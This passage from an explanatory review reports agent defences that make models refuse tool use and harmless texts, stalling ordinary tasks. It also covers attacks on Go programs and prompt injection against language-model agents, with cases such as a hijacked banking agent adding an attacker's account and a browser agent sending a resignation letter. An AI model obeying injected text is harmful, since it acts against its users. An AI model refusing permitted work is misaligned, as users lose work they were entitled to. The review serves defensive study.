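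Retraining changed how the network handles rings. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer that responded very differently when one stone broke a ring. In a retrained network, the activity of these channels on the unbroken ring had changed in much the same way as when a stone broke it. But the improvement didn't carry over reliably to rings with other shapes or different stones inside. These variations make almost no difference to a human, who can usually counter all of them by capturing the stones inside.

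Tseng and colleagues turn this into a standard they call human robustness. Suppose an observer who knows how the game will go picks a moment and hands the next few decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person would consistently turn a loss into a win, the program isn't human-robust. None of the hardened programs meets this standard, since an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

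### Newer networks and human wins in 2026

The May 2024 network was the latest of its size when Tseng and colleagues chose it. KataGo had just begun to release larger networks, which they didn't attack because their modified software couldn't run them. KataGo has since added support for transformers. The results from Tseng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a change of architecture alone removes the weakness, but don't establish how vulnerable today's networks are.

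Players still describe the weakness as current. In an August news report from China, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". The player makes chaotic moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. This closely resembles Pelrine's games, but the report gives no program version or win rate, so it's weak evidence about the latest networks.

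PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* seems to describe a match that Shin Jin-seo won 2–1 against KataGo with a two-stone head start, apparently by ordinary good play. If so, the result has little bearing on whether cyclic attacks still work.

### What a more expensive attack is worth

A defence that can be beaten may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, notes that the new attacks needed more computation than an attack on an undefended KataGo.

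The nine-round victim provides the best support for this argument. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against it without using any of the intermediate victims, as an outsider would have to. Training them took 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days, similar to the original attack. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original attack had won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker also succeeded at 4,096 visits, but training it took more than three times as much compute as training the original.

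The attacker's compute as a share of the victim's total training is a less useful measure of this gain, because most of that training taught KataGo to play Go rather than to resist attacks. The nine-round victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for the June 2022 network, so the hardening and the attackers it used took about 6,600. The outsider attack that needed less compute used 5% as much as the victim's total training, but 21% as much as the defence had added.

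The gain may also be smaller than it looks. An attacker who starts from a published attack needs compute only for the last stage. For the May 2024 network, that stage took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. Wang and colleagues had roughly estimated that a win rate above 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The 293 GPU-day attack reached a 75% win rate against the stronger May 2024 network.

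A person can copy an attack without any training computation. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the elongated rings, after needing more than 20 attempts at 512 visits with the narrower type. A low win rate for a new attacker doesn't show that the network is secure, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly.

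The developer does have one advantage, because resisting a known attack takes less compute than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, training the victim to resist an attacker took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while training the next attacker took between 238 and 1,195. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker has no fixed target. That could work for a Go program, whose developer can collect the lost games and retrain. It offers much less protection to a car or an aircraft, where the first successful attack may already cause a crash.

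## Language-model agents: attacks on the critical steps of a task

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, for instance to search an inbox, edit a file or send a payment. The model reads the result of each call and chooses the next one until it has finished the task. Such an agent is also a policy, and Bissey and colleagues suggest that their CyberStrike analysis could extend to it. The main attack is prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads.

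### The task history as a state

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, write the agent's input at step *t* as

$$c_t=[\,s,\;u,\;(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_{t-1},o_{t-1})\,]$$

Here *s* is the system instruction, which lists the available tools, and *u* is the user's request. Each *a* is an earlier tool call, and each *o* is its result. This history serves as the state, and the action is the next tool call with its arguments. A state-action pair might be "after reading this invoice, pay this account".

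Hostile text in a tool result works much like an observation attack, but it stays in the history and can influence every later action, whereas a false image in Pong is gone by the next frame. The attacker's budget limits where it can write rather than how far it can change each number. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can alter one tool response or a small number of unprivileged files.

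A developer can still measure the damage at a single state by saving the history and the agent's files, then running the agent from there many times. In CyberStrike, the same 100 numbers described every position, so a developer could average over many games the damage from hiding one link. But two task histories almost never match word for word, so the developer has to group them by kind of step before averaging.

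Grouping steps by type can hide a weak state. Suppose a tester attacks 100 steps at which an agent reads an email. At 90 of them, the agent can only write a summary afterwards, and 5% of the attacks succeed. At the other 10, it can also send money, and 60% succeed. The average success rate for "reading an email" is 10.5%, which describes neither situation.

### In through a read, out through a write

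*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 task records with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. A step is benign, an injection point (the agent reads hostile text and later acts on it), hijacked (the action serves the attacker), or a failed injection (the agent reads hostile text but refuses to act on it). In one record, a banking agent looks up the fees for a loan. The result contains a false policy, and at the next step the agent adds the attacker's address as a beneficiary.

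The labels separate the step where the text enters from the step where it does harm. In these records, the text enters through tools that read something, such as a web page or an email. The hijacked steps mostly use tools that change something, for example by running a command or forwarding a message. Under the performance difference lemma, the reading step loses no return, because looking up the fees was the right action, and the writing step accounts for the whole loss. A developer who ranked steps by lost return would find the writing step but miss the reading step, which is where a filter on incoming text would have to work.

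Short diversions are the hardest to detect. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple detector on six summary features of each record, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words. It caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker from the injection to the end, but only 23.1% of those with a single delayed hijacked step and 8.2% of those in which the agent recovered after one or two hijacked steps.

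One language model wrote all the records and their labels, following instructions about the order of the steps, so none of this evidence comes from live agents. The injection comes at step 2 in 1,497 of the 1,500 records where the agent recovers. This reflects the instructions and is not evidence of where real attacks occur. The read-write pattern is also partly true by definition, since hostile text can only reach an agent through something it reads.

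Pinjari and Saint-Germain also asked the same model to check the records, and it rejected 1,494 of 1,500 harmless ones that had been written to look suspicious. This result matters for other experiments that use language models as judges, including the next one, where they judge most of the attacks.

### Planning around what later steps depend on

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG2*, built an attacking agent that looks for the critical steps of a task before attacking. To find them, it reads the user's task and traces which results later decisions will rely on. In a scheduling task, for example, the choice of a time and the final check on the booking both depend on the seemingly routine step of checking who is free. The attacker drafts a plan for attacking these steps, watches the target agent work in a test environment, and adapts the plan as it goes. If the attack fails, it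 reviews the record, revises the plan and tries again in a fresh copy of the environment.

These steps are judged critical from a reading of the task, as when GPT-4o picked states for ULTRA, rather than from rollouts that measure the lost return. Liu and colleagues don't compare their attacks with attacks on randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much the choice of steps matters.

They used 30 tasks, including calendar and file work, banking customer service and patient records. The attacks combine seven strategies, such as splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts, with six channels, such as tool descriptions and the agent's memory. The resulting benchmark, ManipulationArena, contains 888 attack plans, and its records average about 23 tool calls. These are the success rates against six agents, averaged over the seven strategies:

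| Agent software | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 5.5 | 46.8% |
| Codex | GPT-6.1-Sol | 54.2% |
| ZCode | GLM-5.3 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.8% |
| KimiCode | Kimi-3.1-Pro | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 74.4% |

Liu and colleagues developed the plans against the agent in the last row and apparently kept only those that had worked. The plans therefore suit that agent best, which partly explains the ranking. Even against that agent, about a quarter of the plans failed when the attacker reused them. One success is a poor measure of an attack's success rate, for the same reason that the top-ranked CyberStrike component looks worse than it is.

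### Where the repair is aimed

Liu and colleagues then made three changes to harden the Qwen3.8-27B agent, using records of successful attacks from scenarios outside the test.

One part of the agent that can be changed is the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. An analysis program groups the agent's failures by the rule it broke. Another program then writes either a new instruction for the model or a coded check. For example, a check might stop an agent that has permission only to read a record from changing it many steps later. Liu and colleagues screen the changes for anything tied to a particular task or a known attack, and test them on 50 validation tasks.

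They also retrain the agent's model. A language model first finds the point at or just before the unsafe decision. A second step keeps the history up to that point, including the hostile text, and writes a safer continuation. A third step filters out bad continuations, and the agent's model learns to imitate the rest. This gives it examples of what to do instead, which the BipedalWalker repair lacked because it had only recordings of falls. But nobody runs the continuations in the environment, so some that look right may not work.

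The last addition is a guard, a smaller model called AgentDoG-Step that judges proposed actions before they take effect.

So the training does not concentrate on the steps that the attacker identified. If the attacker corrupts the availability check and the agent then makes an unauthorised booking, the correction starts at the booking. That may well be the better place to start, since the agent was right to check availability. But Liu and colleagues don't try starting corrections at other steps, so we can't tell from their results whether starting at the unsafe decision helps, or whether any safe examples would have worked as well.

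The table below includes two attack benchmarks from other research groups, AgentLAB and AutoControl Arena. The last column shows accuracy on BFCL-v3, a test of ordinary tool use with no attacker.

| Version of the agent | ManipulationArena | AgentLAB | AutoControl Arena | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.8% | 35.1% | 13.7% | 75.3% |
| Round 1, no guard | 28.0% | 28.7% | 7.6% | 66.7% |
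| Round 1, with guard | 21.4% | 22.1% | 4.3% | 67.4% |
| Round 2, no guard | 25.7% | 26.5% | 7.4% | 65.2% |
| Round 2, with guard | 24.2% | 21.1% | 3.7% | 64.9% |

The repair also reduces the success of attacks it wasn't built for, but by varying amounts. Without the guard, the first round cut attack success by 57% on ManipulationArena, 44% on AutoControl Arena and 18% on AgentLAB. The hardening data and ManipulationArena share an attack method, which probably explains some of the difference.

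The ManipulationArena test is between a replay and an adaptive attack. The attacker adjusts a stored plan to what the hardened agent does, but it can't write a new plan or try again after a failure. KataGo's hardened networks also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

The agent's clean accuracy had fallen by 8 points after the first round and by 10 after the second, although Liu and colleagues describe its usefulness as preserved. The guard didn't cause the drop, because accuracy was about the same without it. The second round reduced accuracy further and brought little benefit. With the guard in place, that round lowered attack success by about a point or less on the two outside benchmarks and raised it by nearly 3 points on ManipulationArena, though the increase could be due to chance.

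### Attackers trained in simulation

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. While composing an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The model revises the draft and repeats this several times before it produces a final version.

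In one case it planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI retrains the agent against this attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. Mei and colleagues' driving curriculum similarly favoured scenarios in which the policy was likely to fail. Both methods select whole attacks or scenarios, not steps within a task. OpenAI had already released the retrained model to all Atlas users when it published the account in December 2025. It gave no success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers cannot tell how much the retraining helped. It also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

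GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a later and much larger version of the idea. It trains an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. In each round, the training program picks a task and a point at which to insert an attack, usually a tool call. The attacker tests draft attacks on the defender and submits a final one, which the program inserts before resuming the defender from that point. Resuming mid-task resembles RICE's restarts, except that the program picks a point that suits the context and doesn't measure whether it is critical.

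Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI counted six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the hostile text is in the user's own message, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to hostile text that arrives in a tool result halfway through a task. Outsiders can't easily check the figure with the same attacker, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

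### Defences that stop ordinary work

An agent can avoid all prompt injection by refusing every task. Li and Zhao tested how close some defences come to this, using small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data using special markers. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. The last column comes from a separate set of 61 harmless texts that contain security terms.

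| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | none | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

At the first step, the agent has read only its instructions and the user's request, so hostile text cannot explain the failures. Models with SecAlign often refused to use their tools, and models with StruQ mostly produced malformed calls. The agent software treats a refusal as an error and prompts the model again. If the model keeps refusing, the task reaches its ten-step limit. Mistral with SecAlign finished one of 97 tasks.

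Some of Li and Zhao's results don't fit their description of these loops as unrecoverable. Llama-3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. The completion rates also don't quite measure clean performance, because Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results, for defended and undefended models alike.

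The defences also made the model less resistant to attack. Llama-3 refused 82.7% of 289 difficult attacks with no defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. Li and Zhao think the training teaches models to react to words such as "bypass" instead of recognising a threat, so they refuse technical documentation and miss disguised attacks. However, Li and Zhao wrote these attacks to get past keyword matching, so the defences probably do better against a more typical mixture than these figures suggest.

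In the same paper, Meta SecAlign, Meta's own version of the defence, completed 85.6% of the tasks, one percentage point below undefended Llama-3. It runs on the slightly newer Llama-3.1, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that defence training in general breaks agents. The effect on larger models is also unknown.

Wrong refusals add up over a long task in agents of any size, as false alarms did for SafeFall. Li and Zhao note that developers commonly accept a defence that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of harmless requests in single-turn tests. If an agent wrongly refused 5% of its steps, and the errors were independent, it would hit at least one refusal in 40% of ten-step tasks and 69% of 23-step tasks. It would recover from some of these refusals, as Llama-3 did. WocaR-RL's agents also gave up some clean return for robustness, but a slightly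 worse move lowered their score by only a few points, whereas one refusal can end a language-model agent's task. GPT-Red's training counters wrong refusals by rewarding the defender for finishing its original task as well as for resisting the attack.
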